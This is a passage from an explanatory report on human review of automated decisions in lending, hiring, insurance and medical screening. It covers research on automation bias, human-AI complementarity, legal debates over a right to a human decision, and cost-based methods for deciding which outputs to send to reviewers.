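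The value of a loan officer's review therefore depends largely on whether she learns anything the model lacks. Car dealers send applications to lenders electronically, and Khoei describes analysts who work from the application and credit file and may call the dealer if something doesn't match. These analysts have little information that a model couldn't use. By contrast, the Chinese officers spoke to every applicant, and the suppliers with the slider had often dealt with their customers for years. Even in those cases, discretion helped only with firms about which little was publicly known. In the spring of 2020, anyone who followed the news had information about the coming months that wasn't in the models.

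This is also why rereading the same file is a poor use of a loan officer's time. She has the same facts as the model and is worse at combining them, so her disagreements with it will often be mistakes. The managers who overrode a job test and hired people who left sooner were probably in a similar position.

### Refusals that profit doesn't count

Most of these studies measure success by profit or repayment, so they judge decisions from the lender's side. If a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on one that defaults, it breaks even when 20% of borrowers default. Refusing 100 people who each have a 25% chance of default avoids an expected loss of $25,000, so every refusal counts as correct by the lender's measure, even though about 75 of those people would have repaid.

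Wrongly refused applicants barely appear in the data either. The car lender's results cover only the loans it made, and privacy law bars the Chinese lender from keeping information on people it turned down. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't distort their comparison, because officers rarely refuse anyone the model approves, so the missing applicants are people both refused. That is reasonable when measuring what officers add to the model, but it also means nobody can tell how many of those applicants were creditworthy.

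Wang and colleagues' experiment is the main exception. According to Lu, people working with the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing the number of risky borrowers approved. If this result holds elsewhere, human review can help applicants at little cost to the lender.

Profit can also make a loan look better than it was for the borrower. The Chinese lender usually recovers at least the principal, partly because it contacts the relatives and business associates of people who don't pay, and sues if that fails. A loan that ended this way might still count in the officer's favour. Profit also might not reveal the kind of discrimination that banking professionals failed to prevent in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

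The refusals most worth a loan officer's time are therefore those where the applicant can supply a fact the model lacked. The EU's right to give one's point of view suits this well, because applicants can give the officer new information along with their request. In the example, an officer who looked only at the scores of the 100 people refused could not tell which 75 would repay. If one applicant explained that her unpaid debt dated from an illness and showed a new employment contract, the officer would have a reason to treat her differently from the other 99.

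## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them?

A system's output affects where reviewers look and what they expect to find, which makes its errors harder to notice. Reviewers also miss errors because they often have no information beyond what the system has, and because agreeing is usually easier and safer than disagreeing. They do better when they have information of their own and form a view before they see the output. The evidence for most other remedies is weak or mixed.

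### How errors get past a reviewer

People show automation bias when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for looking carefully themselves, according to a standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring. This bias leads to commission errors, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which she overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

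Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how often 28 pathology experts made commission errors, giving up a correct answer for an AI system's wrong one. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with the system's estimate. The system's estimates improved their results overall, but the experts made commission errors at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of these reversals may be noise, since people also change their answers between two unaided attempts.

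Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull of a figure that someone has already seen. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (system's estimate − own first estimate).

Suppose an insurer's physician would have allowed 30 days of nursing care, sees a prediction of 16 and settles on 23. He has given the prediction a weight of (23 − 30) / (16 − 30), or 0.5. In the pathology experiment, the system's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and more when time was short. Averaging the two estimates is sensible if they are independent and equally good. But if the patient needs 30 days, she loses a week of care. If the physician saw the prediction before making his own estimate, no one can tell that he would have allowed 30 days.

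Reviewers probably become less vigilant when errors are rare, though the direct evidence is thin. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study in which mammogram readers failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had not flagged. It attributes this to falling vigilance, but trust in the computer could also explain it. Still, a recruiter who checks 40 files a day from a system that errs once in 200 will see about one error a week. She gets little practice at recognising errors and has good reason to expect the next file to be fine.

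Attention doesn't help much if the reviewer has only the same information as the model. This is why loan officers added value mainly when they had learned something from the borrower that wasn't in the data.

Incentives can make it safer for reviewers to agree with a model. Suppose a loan officer suspects that a recommendation to lend is wrong. If she accepts it and the borrower defaults, her manager will blame the model. If she refuses, she will have extra paperwork and the lost business will count against her. So she may accept the recommendation even if she doesn't trust the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues more generally that over-reliance is often a rational response to incentives.

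Some field evidence comes from a setting where disagreeing with a tool took extra work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation if a risk tool's score met the threshold for a mandatory one. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 71% of the cases whose correct scores met that threshold, up from 58% before. The scores themselves, rather than the approval requirement, may explain part of that rise.

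Reviewers who look at one case at a time can miss unfair patterns in both the system's outputs and their own overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A judge could have a plausible reason for each override and still miss the pattern.

### Are people and AI better together?

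*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) above people working alone, but 0.23 below either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

How well the combination did depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team in the meta-analysis tested both situations with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with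 the AI 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for many review programmes, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms the staff who will then check it. But the results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, so the average is a poor predictor of results at any particular hospital or bank.

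Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give the problem a formal treatment. They describe each case with three digits, which record whether the human's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). Assume that the final decision never departs from an answer on which human and AI agree. It then follows from their definitions that the combination beats the AI alone only if

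Pr(101) > Pr(010),

and beats the human alone only if

Pr(011) > Pr(100).

Review improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more AI errors than they introduce by overriding correct decisions. Overall accuracy isn't enough to predict this, because it also matters whether the reviewer and the AI make mistakes on different cases. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which the AI's large advantage over people discouraged them from correcting it. They also found that combining human and AI judgment could improve accuracy despite automation bias, if their errors were unrelated enough.

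A later re-analysis of Vaccaro's 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people could learn to work better with AI. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. Among studies that showed explanations of the AI's output, human–AI combinations scored 0.31 below the better of the human or the AI alone when people got no feedback, and 0.30 above it when they did.

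The positive figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the set varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger than their evidence that feedback helps. A loan officer who has used a scoring system for years has had more chance to learn its weaknesses than someone on her thirtieth case.

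### Experts doing their own work

Automation bias may also be weaker among people who do the task for a living. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

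This is a small set of studies, and the breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts on realistic tasks. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians chose the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the system suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the system was wrong.

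The Allegheny hotline offers better evidence because the errors were accidental and the decisions were real. Its workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that turns public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault fed the tool some wrong values, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

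Workers caught many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The visits supported these choices, as social workers offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They declined 34% of all investigations the tool marked as mandatory and 43% of those it marked by mistake, so they still went along with most of the false flags.

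The erroneous scores here were ones the tool had miscalculated, and workers could often see the correct facts in the county's records. Such errors are easier to notice than a correctly calculated score that will turn out to be a bad prediction. Many of the miscalculations were also small.

Still, the workers had several advantages that laboratory subjects usually lack. They had heard the caller's account, which the tool didn't have. They also had access to the original records and time to search them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and a real child's safety depended on the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these mattered most, and wondered whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The same question applies to any employer whose experienced staff are about to retire.

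### What helps, and what it costs

Of the common remedies, the best supported is having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's output. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people who form a view first can use AI more appropriately and decide more accurately, while those who see a recommendation first rely on it more. *Human-AI Complementarity* also reports that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. The safety-net alert in the German breast screening study worked on this principle.

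Reviewers take longer when they read each file and record their own judgment before seeing the system's output. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes and checking an output against it takes three, 100 files take nearly 17 hours instead of 5. An organisation that bought the system to save labour will be tempted to drop this step. But a manager can also compare the recorded judgments with the final decisions to measure how strongly the output influenced the reviewer.

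Explanations have a much weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, contrastive explanations, which say why the system chose one answer over another, make people follow less bad advice but also reject more good advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations helped when checking the output was easier than doing the whole task. For example, a recruiter can easily check "Rejected because the nursing licence has expired" by looking at the licence, but can't easily check a list of 30 weighted factors.

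Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference in Vaccaro's analysis. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests one reason. It examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's answers helped people on the questions it got right but gave no meaningful gain on the others. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. When a model has low confidence, hiding its answer from reviewers may therefore help more than showing it with a warning.

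Warnings also don't help reviewers catch errors the system makes with confidence. And some reviewers may respond badly to a system that sometimes declines to answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) raises the possibility that declining to answer makes self-described experts more willing to accept the system's other advice and novices less willing, even though novices depend on that advice more.

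Feedback on outcomes is promising, for the reasons Berger and colleagues give, but it is hardest to provide where reviewers need it most. A loan officer can learn which of her approvals were bad but not which of her refusals were (the selective labels problem), so feedback will probably teach her to refuse more people. Feedback may also teach reviewers to defer to the AI instead of watching for its errors. In three studies with data on individual cases, people who received useful signals learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. That improves accuracy but doesn't show that they learned to catch the AI's errors.

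The case for a second independent reviewer rests mostly on arithmetic. The large breast screening studies compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so they don't show what a second person adds to a first. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, if both reviewers have a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, and their mistakes are independent, the result depends on who can change an output.

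| Arrangement | Wrong outputs left | Right outputs spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Two reviewers, either can change the output | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to change it | 32 | Fewer than 1 | About 32 |

A second reviewer who can overrule the system alone catches more of its errors but raises the total number of errors, because the reviewers also overturn more correct outputs. Requiring both reviewers to agree before overruling the system lowers the total but leaves more of the system's errors in place. If the outputs are refusals of medical care, requiring agreement leaves 32 patients wrongly refused instead of 8. Both arrangements roughly double the labour, and the second reviewer adds less if both see the same score first, as with the mammogram readers.

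Regulators mention training more than any other remedy, and it helps somewhat. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites research in which teams did better after learning where people and AI are each strong or weak. But planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites older research showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Courses on AI also take time from practice at the underlying job, which may have been the Allegheny workers' greatest advantage.

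### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks the weakness of these remedies undermines the laws themselves. Of the 41 laws and policy documents on government algorithms he examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion often makes results worse because people tend to override correct outputs. Meaningful involvement requires reviewers to judge predictions from a system that the agency adopted because it predicts better than they do, and judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

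Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can then use a tool that nobody would trust on its own, and blame the reviewer when it fails. In his example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a face recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and the investigators had not chosen to buy it.

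Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in a written report before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the use crosses no ethical red line, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can, from tests with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency adopted the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight afterward.

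The hotline study is the best factual reply to Green's argument that people fail at oversight. If Allegheny County had acted on the scores automatically, a technical fault would have determined which families it investigated. Green mentions the study but sets it against a larger body of research in which people oversee algorithms poorly. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey and Berger and colleagues' re-analysis both weaken that evidence, since much of it comes from tests of people who had little experience of the task or no chance to learn. Green himself calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight.

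Another reply is that Green defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces an output. Gaube and colleagues use a wider definition, under which that judgment is only one layer and effective oversight often needs several. A reviewer who notices three bad scores in a week is much more useful if someone has the power to fix the model.

Green argues that even effective reviewers would help to legitimise a system that violates people's rights, so evidence that reviewers perform well would not answer the charge that human oversight gives false reassurance. This is a good reason to decide separately whether the system should exist, but a weaker reason to deny someone a human review once it does. A patient whose insurer has misread her notes needs a person to correct the decision, whatever a legislature later concludes about the software.

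Green's proposal has practical problems too. Tests on members of the public may underrate trained staff, if the survey is right that online workers show more automation bias. In hiring and lending, missing outcome data makes it hard to tell which outputs a reviewer should have changed. A private employer has no city council to approve its report, but it could still show one to a regulator or a works council. The most useful part would be evidence that its reviewers can catch the system's errors.

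## Which consequences make a decision worth a human's time?

Human review is most useful where a wrong decision would do serious harm and the reviewer has a realistic chance of preventing it. Reviewers miss many errors and change some correct decisions to wrong ones, so an organisation has to choose which decisions to send them, based on how those decisions affect people. If a statute requires more review than this reasoning supports, the organisation must follow the statute.

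### Rights, money and harm that lasts

A decision warrants review on legal grounds when it changes someone's rights or status. A dismissal ends a contract, and an insurer that stops paying for a nursing home ends an entitlement. Rights usually come with conditions, so a reviewer can often establish whether the person met them. A job rejection doesn't take away an existing right, and there may be no rule that settles who should have got the job. But it can still change someone's life, so reviewing decisions only on legal grounds would leave out too much.

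The financial ground depends on the loss to the person, which can be large even when the organisation has little at stake. Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman $1,000 to repair the car she drives to work. The lender would have earned $60 on the loan, and half an hour of a loan officer's time costs $30. If the lender counts only its own money, a review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of correcting a wrong refusal. If losing the car would cost her $1,500 in wages, including her loss lowers that threshold to about 2%, so reviewing only large loans would protect the lender much better than it would protect her.

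The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. A $300 cut in a credit limit may leave one customer unable to buy food, while another may never notice it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK regulator's draft guidance says that a decision's significance depends partly on whom it affects. An organisation that can't confidently identify vulnerable people should apply the safeguards to everyone.

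Some grounds for human review are ethical. A lender can restore a credit limit the next day, but a patient can't regain the months in which an overlooked tumour grew. A person who is very ill, or who can't read the language of the decision letter, may be unable to object. The data may also omit the decisive circumstance. Attendance software may correctly count 14 late arrivals without recording that the employee was caring for a dying parent. Whether that excuses her is a moral judgment. Even Green, who doubts that human oversight works, accepts that individual justice requires human judgment in decisions that depend on ethics and context.

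Someone should also be accountable for a decision that blames a person. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now, but would make the same guess if it were another colour. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen if the screen were another colour.

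A fraud score can resemble the owner's guess. If nine in ten drivers with a certain pattern of trips are cheating, the honest tenth driver gets the same score as the others. The score may justify an investigation, but someone should look at what he did before the company accuses him. Huq thinks this argument applies only to a limited extent, because it concerns blame and deterrence, while most of the automated government decisions he discusses are predictions. He adds that a machine can also be given evidence about the individual.

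### Correcting mistakes and giving people a hearing

An organisation may involve a human to correct errors or because it owes the affected person a hearing. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles for humans in automated systems and treat correction separately from dignity and accountability. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which concerns courts, makes a similar distinction: contesting a decision has instrumental value because it can correct errors, and intrinsic value because it respects the person's dignity.

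Either reason can justify review where the other doesn't. If software marks a woman's mammogram as normal, a radiologist's review helps her only if it might find a cancer that the software missed. She has nothing to tell the radiologist about the image, and a second program would be the better check if it found more cancers than the radiologist did.

The employee with 14 late arrivals is in the opposite position. Suppose the records are right and 99 of 100 such reviews still end in dismissal. If each review takes an hour, the employer spends 100 hours to change one result, which is an inefficient way to correct errors. But she is about to lose her job over her own conduct, so she has a strong claim to explain it first to someone who can change the result.

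The reason for review also affects how to carry it out. An expert can correct errors using only the file, without knowing whose it is. A hearing must let the person affected present her case and get an answer to it. Auditing a random sample of decisions may improve the system for everyone, but it doesn't give the people affected a chance to be heard.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq examines four possible justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right. He writes mainly about governments, but much of his argument also applies to employers, insurers and lenders.

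Huq objects that adding a person can increase the total number of errors. He compares US federal sentencing guidelines to a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The comparison is imperfect because judges gained discretion over every sentence, whereas a review on request starts with someone saying that a particular thing is wrong. Greater disparity also doesn't show which sentences were mistaken. Still, Huq's conclusion fits the evidence that managers who overruled a job test hired worse people.

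Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. A hurried official may dislike a welfare claimant or judge her failings to her face, so she might prefer a machine. This is a good argument for letting people decline a hearing, but a weak one against offering it.

The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq replies that any system makes some errors, so the important question is whether the system was flawed. He argues that if people could ask for review, some who had been correctly refused would also ask, and reviewers couldn't reliably tell them from people who, like Taylor, had been wrongly refused. He adds that new facts would seldom matter where the law fixes which facts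 count.

He would rather correct the data and test the whole system. He tentatively suggests replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) likewise contrasts the legal impulse to put a human in the loop with evidence that automation works well in fields such as healthcare and finance.

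Better data next year would not have helped Taylor get housing this year, though. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. Complaints can also help with the repairs that Huq wants. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover an error that affects many. If a background check confused Taylor with somebody else, it may be confusing other people in the same way. Even when the law specifies which facts count, a record of those facts can be wrong.

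In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to a broader argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. The three therefore disagree mainly about predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay.

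Huq's argument about predictions is convincing when a reviewer would only reread the file, but less so when the person affected knows a fact that the system lacks. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time. A hearing justified only by that preference would then be harder to defend, but Taylor would still need someone to correct the record.

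### Reviewers who absorb the blame

Adding a reviewer can also make it harder to hold the right person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame someone who had little control over what the system did. The nearest human takes the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

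Suppose an insurer gives a physician 400 recommended refusals to sign in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Her name goes on the letters, so if a patient is harmed, the insurer can say that a doctor decided, even though she didn't choose the software, the medical criteria or the workload. The patient gets no real review, and the executive who set the workload escapes scrutiny.

The principle that someone ought to answer for a decision therefore supports naming the person who chose the system, set its cut-off and decided how much time reviewers would have. It is a poor reason to add a reviewer's signature. Reviewers can still deserve blame, as when a physician has 20 minutes and ignores clear notes. But if the insurer can't give her enough time, it would do better to admit that the decision is automated and make a senior manager answer for it.

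### When good news is wrong

Many rules require review only of adverse decisions. This makes sense for insurers, which look for wrong approvals anyway.

In cancer screening, the same rule would be dangerous. If radiologists read only the scans that software marked as suspicious, they could correct false alarms but could not find cancers the software had missed. A woman whose cancer was missed wouldn't ask for a review either, because she would think she was well. Reviewers should therefore check the results whose errors do the most harm, especially if nobody else has a reason to check them.

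Loans fall between these cases. A borrower welcomes an approval but may later be unable to make the payments. The lender usually loses money too, so it has some reason to avoid such loans, but much less if it can recover the debt by selling the borrower's car. Checking a sample of approvals would show whether the lender is approving people who can't afford to repay.

Reversing a refusal may also harm someone else. Huq gives the example of welfare money going to an undeserving claimant instead of a needy one. In hiring, if an employer offers a fixed number of interviews, say 20, and a reviewer reinstates a rejected applicant, another applicant loses a place, perhaps without any review. The employer can avoid this by adding a twenty-first interview, which takes little extra work.

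### Before the decision or on request?

Review on request takes less of reviewers' time than review before a decision takes effect, because few people ask for it. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only about one denial in nine. Review on request protects people less when many of those with a good case don't ask for it.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Prior review takes 10 minutes a file and corrects 60% of the wrong refusals. Review on request takes 20 minutes a file but corrects 80% of the wrong refusals it covers, because people bring new facts. In both request scenarios below, 120 people ask for review. The figures leave out correct refusals that reviewers wrongly reverse.

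| Arrangement | Hours of review | Wrong refusals corrected | Corrections per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of all 1,000 | 167 | 60 | 3.6 |
| On request, if 30 of the 100 wrongly refused people ask | 40 | 24 | 6.0 |
| On request, if only 12 of them ask | 40 | About 10 | 2.4 |

If people who were wrongly refused are much more likely than others to ask for a review, review on request achieves more per hour, but it leaves 76 people wrongly refused instead of 40. If they are no more likely to ask, it achieves less per hour and still leaves more people wrongly refused.

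Huq expects wealth, social class and access to information to predict who appeals. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a related pattern, in which better-off people get human attention while everyone else deals with machines. An organisation can reduce this inequality by including a simple form for requesting review in the refusal letter and accepting requests by phone. It should also check which groups request it.

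*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes Kaminski and Urban's distinction between contestation rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance such things as notice, deadlines and how to complain, while a standard only gives people a right to contest a decision and leaves the procedure to others. A refused borrower who knows whom to contact and when to expect an answer is in a much better position than one who has only a general right. Kaminski and Urban also distinguish purely procedural rights from those that give substantive grounds for a challenge. A borrower with only procedural rights may get a prompt reply but have no substantive basis for disputing the refusal.

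Review on request fails when people are harmed while they wait for it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which Bellovin discusses in *Contestability*, the US Supreme Court held that the state had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because people did not have to be poor to receive them. These constitutional duties bind governments, but a patient with private insurance can be just as unable to wait.

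An organisation can also delay the decision's effect until the time for requests has passed. An insurer, for example, could keep paying for a nursing home until it has answered the patient's objection. This protects people who ask for a review, but a patient with dementia and no relatives may never ask. Prior review is therefore better when the person can't realistically object, doesn't know anything is wrong, or would suffer lasting harm before anyone replied.

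### Twelve decisions

The recommendations below assume that reviewers have enough time and the authority to change the result.

| Decision | Recommended review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a job interview | None | The applicant can ask for another time, provided that someone answers |
| Rejecting a CV at the first screening | Sampling, plus review on request | The loss may be large, but a recruiter who checks scores one by one adds little |
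| Suspending a courier for suspected fraud | Prior review | Her income stops at once, and a person can investigate the accusation |
| Dismissing an employee | Prior review with a hearing | She loses her livelihood and may be able to explain what happened |
| Approving payment for treatment | Sampling | The insurer already has a financial reason to look for wrong approvals |
| Refusing payment on medical grounds | Prior review | Delay can do lasting harm, and few patients appeal |
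| Ending a hospital or nursing-home stay | Prior review | A frail patient may get worse before an appeal succeeds |
| Marking a screening scan as normal | Prior review | The patient has no reason to ask, and a missed cancer may become untreatable |
| Making a small cut to a credit limit | Review on request | The lender can restore the limit quickly, and the customer knows whether the cut matters |
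| Refusing a small personal loan | Review on request | The applicant can correct the record or explain an old debt |
| Refusing a mortgage | Prior review after the applicant comments | She may lose the home she hoped to buy, and her comments may add something new |
| Approving a loan with high repayments | Sampling | Harm appears later, and a pattern of missed payments will reveal it |

The CV rejection is the most debatable of these. A rejected applicant may lose a good job because of something the software left out, which seems to call for prior review. But recruiters who confirm scores one at a time miss much of the bias, and at high volumes they have little time to find other errors. If only 15 people apply, the employer should read every CV. It should also check any rejection that rests on a single fact, such as a missing licence, because that takes seconds.

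The timing of human review matters for a mortgage because the seller may accept another offer before the lender reverses a refusal. To avoid this, the lender could send the applicant a provisional refusal with its reasons and give her a week to respond before a loan officer decides. The officer would then have her answer as well as the file the model used.

Whether a decision warrants review can also depend on the person's circumstances. If a lender knows that a customer is struggling to pay for essentials, it should have someone check even a small cut to her credit limit before it takes effect.

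Better software would change some rows more than others. Radiologists read scans that the software marks normal to find missed cancers, so if trials showed that the software alone missed no more cancers than radiologists did, a screening programme could have them read only a sample of those scans. More accurate attendance records would not remove the need for a hearing before a dismissal, because the employee might still have a good reason for being late.

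## How can limited review be aimed at the cases most likely to be wrong?

An organisation gets the most from its reviewers by sending them cases where the output is likely to be wrong and a reviewer is likely to notice the error. Several methods estimate which outputs are likely to be wrong, but all of them miss some errors that a model makes with high confidence, and some refer cases involving people from under-represented groups for review more often than other cases. Some decisions, such as dismissals, need human review for other reasons, however unlikely an error is.

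### What one review is worth

Only two results of a review change anything. If the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, someone avoids a loss. If the output is right and the reviewer changes it, someone suffers one. The expected value of reviewing a case is therefore

*V* = *p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss that a correction averts, *f* the false override rate, *M* the loss from a wrong override and *c* the cost of the review.

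Take a lender that reviews refused loans, with invented figures. A wrong refusal costs the applicant and the lender $2,000 between them, and wrongly reversing a sound refusal costs $1,000. Reviewers spoil 5% of the sound refusals they see, and each review costs $30. Setting *V* to zero gives the break-even point:

*p* = (*c* + *f* × *M*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *M*).

If reviewers catch half of the wrong refusals, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 80 / 1,050, or 7.6%. If they catch only a fifth, the threshold rises to 80 / 450, or 17.8%.

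| Chance that the refusal is wrong | Value of a review if *d* = 50% | Value of a review if *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$27.50 | −$57.50 |
| 10% | $25 | −$35 |
| 20% | $130 | $10 |
| 40% | $340 | $100 |

A lender shouldn't rank its files by the chance of error alone, because the reviewer's chance of catching the error matters as much. Reviewing a refusal with a 40% chance of being wrong is worth $20 if the reviewer would catch 10% of such errors. Reviewing one with a 20% chance is worth $170 if she would catch 60% of them, perhaps because a phone call to the applicant's employer would settle the matter.

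Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones they see. Reviewing all 1,000 loses $27,500 by this measure. If the lender can pick out 100 refusals that include 23 of the wrong ones, reviewing only those gains $16,150. But the reviewers then correct about 12 wrong refusals instead of 25, so targeting leaves more applicants wrongly refused.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

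The oldest way to estimate *p* uses the model's own probabilities. Chow (1957) let a character-reading machine reject a character instead of guessing, which researchers call a reject option, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In selective classification, a model answers only if its confidence passes a threshold.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for when a machine should decline to answer a question with two possible answers. If an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the machine should answer only when one answer has a probability above 0.8. The value formula gives the same rule if the reviewer never makes a mistake: review is worthwhile when the probability of an error, *p*, is greater than *c* / *L*, the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. For the refused loans, that threshold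 would be 1.5%. A reviewer who misses half of the errors and wrongly overturns some correct refusals makes the threshold about five times higher.

An organisation can also start from the number of cases its staff can handle. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to display this relation, as a curve of one rate against the other. A lender could read off the curve how many errors would remain if it sent 5% or 10% of its cases to people.

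The measure of uncertainty has to fit the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, which is highest when the model puts the probability at 50%. That suits a model that switches its answer at 50%, but a lender might refuse anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. An applicant at 50% would have the highest possible entropy and still be a clear refusal. An applicant at 21% would have lower entropy, but one new fact could much more easily change the decision. This lender should look for cases near 20%.

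### Unfamiliar files and disagreeing models

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction. The first is ambiguity, where the model can't determine the right answer from the data it has. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but only one repays. More training data won't help if the deciding fact was never recorded. Such cases are worth reviewing only if the reviewer can find new information.

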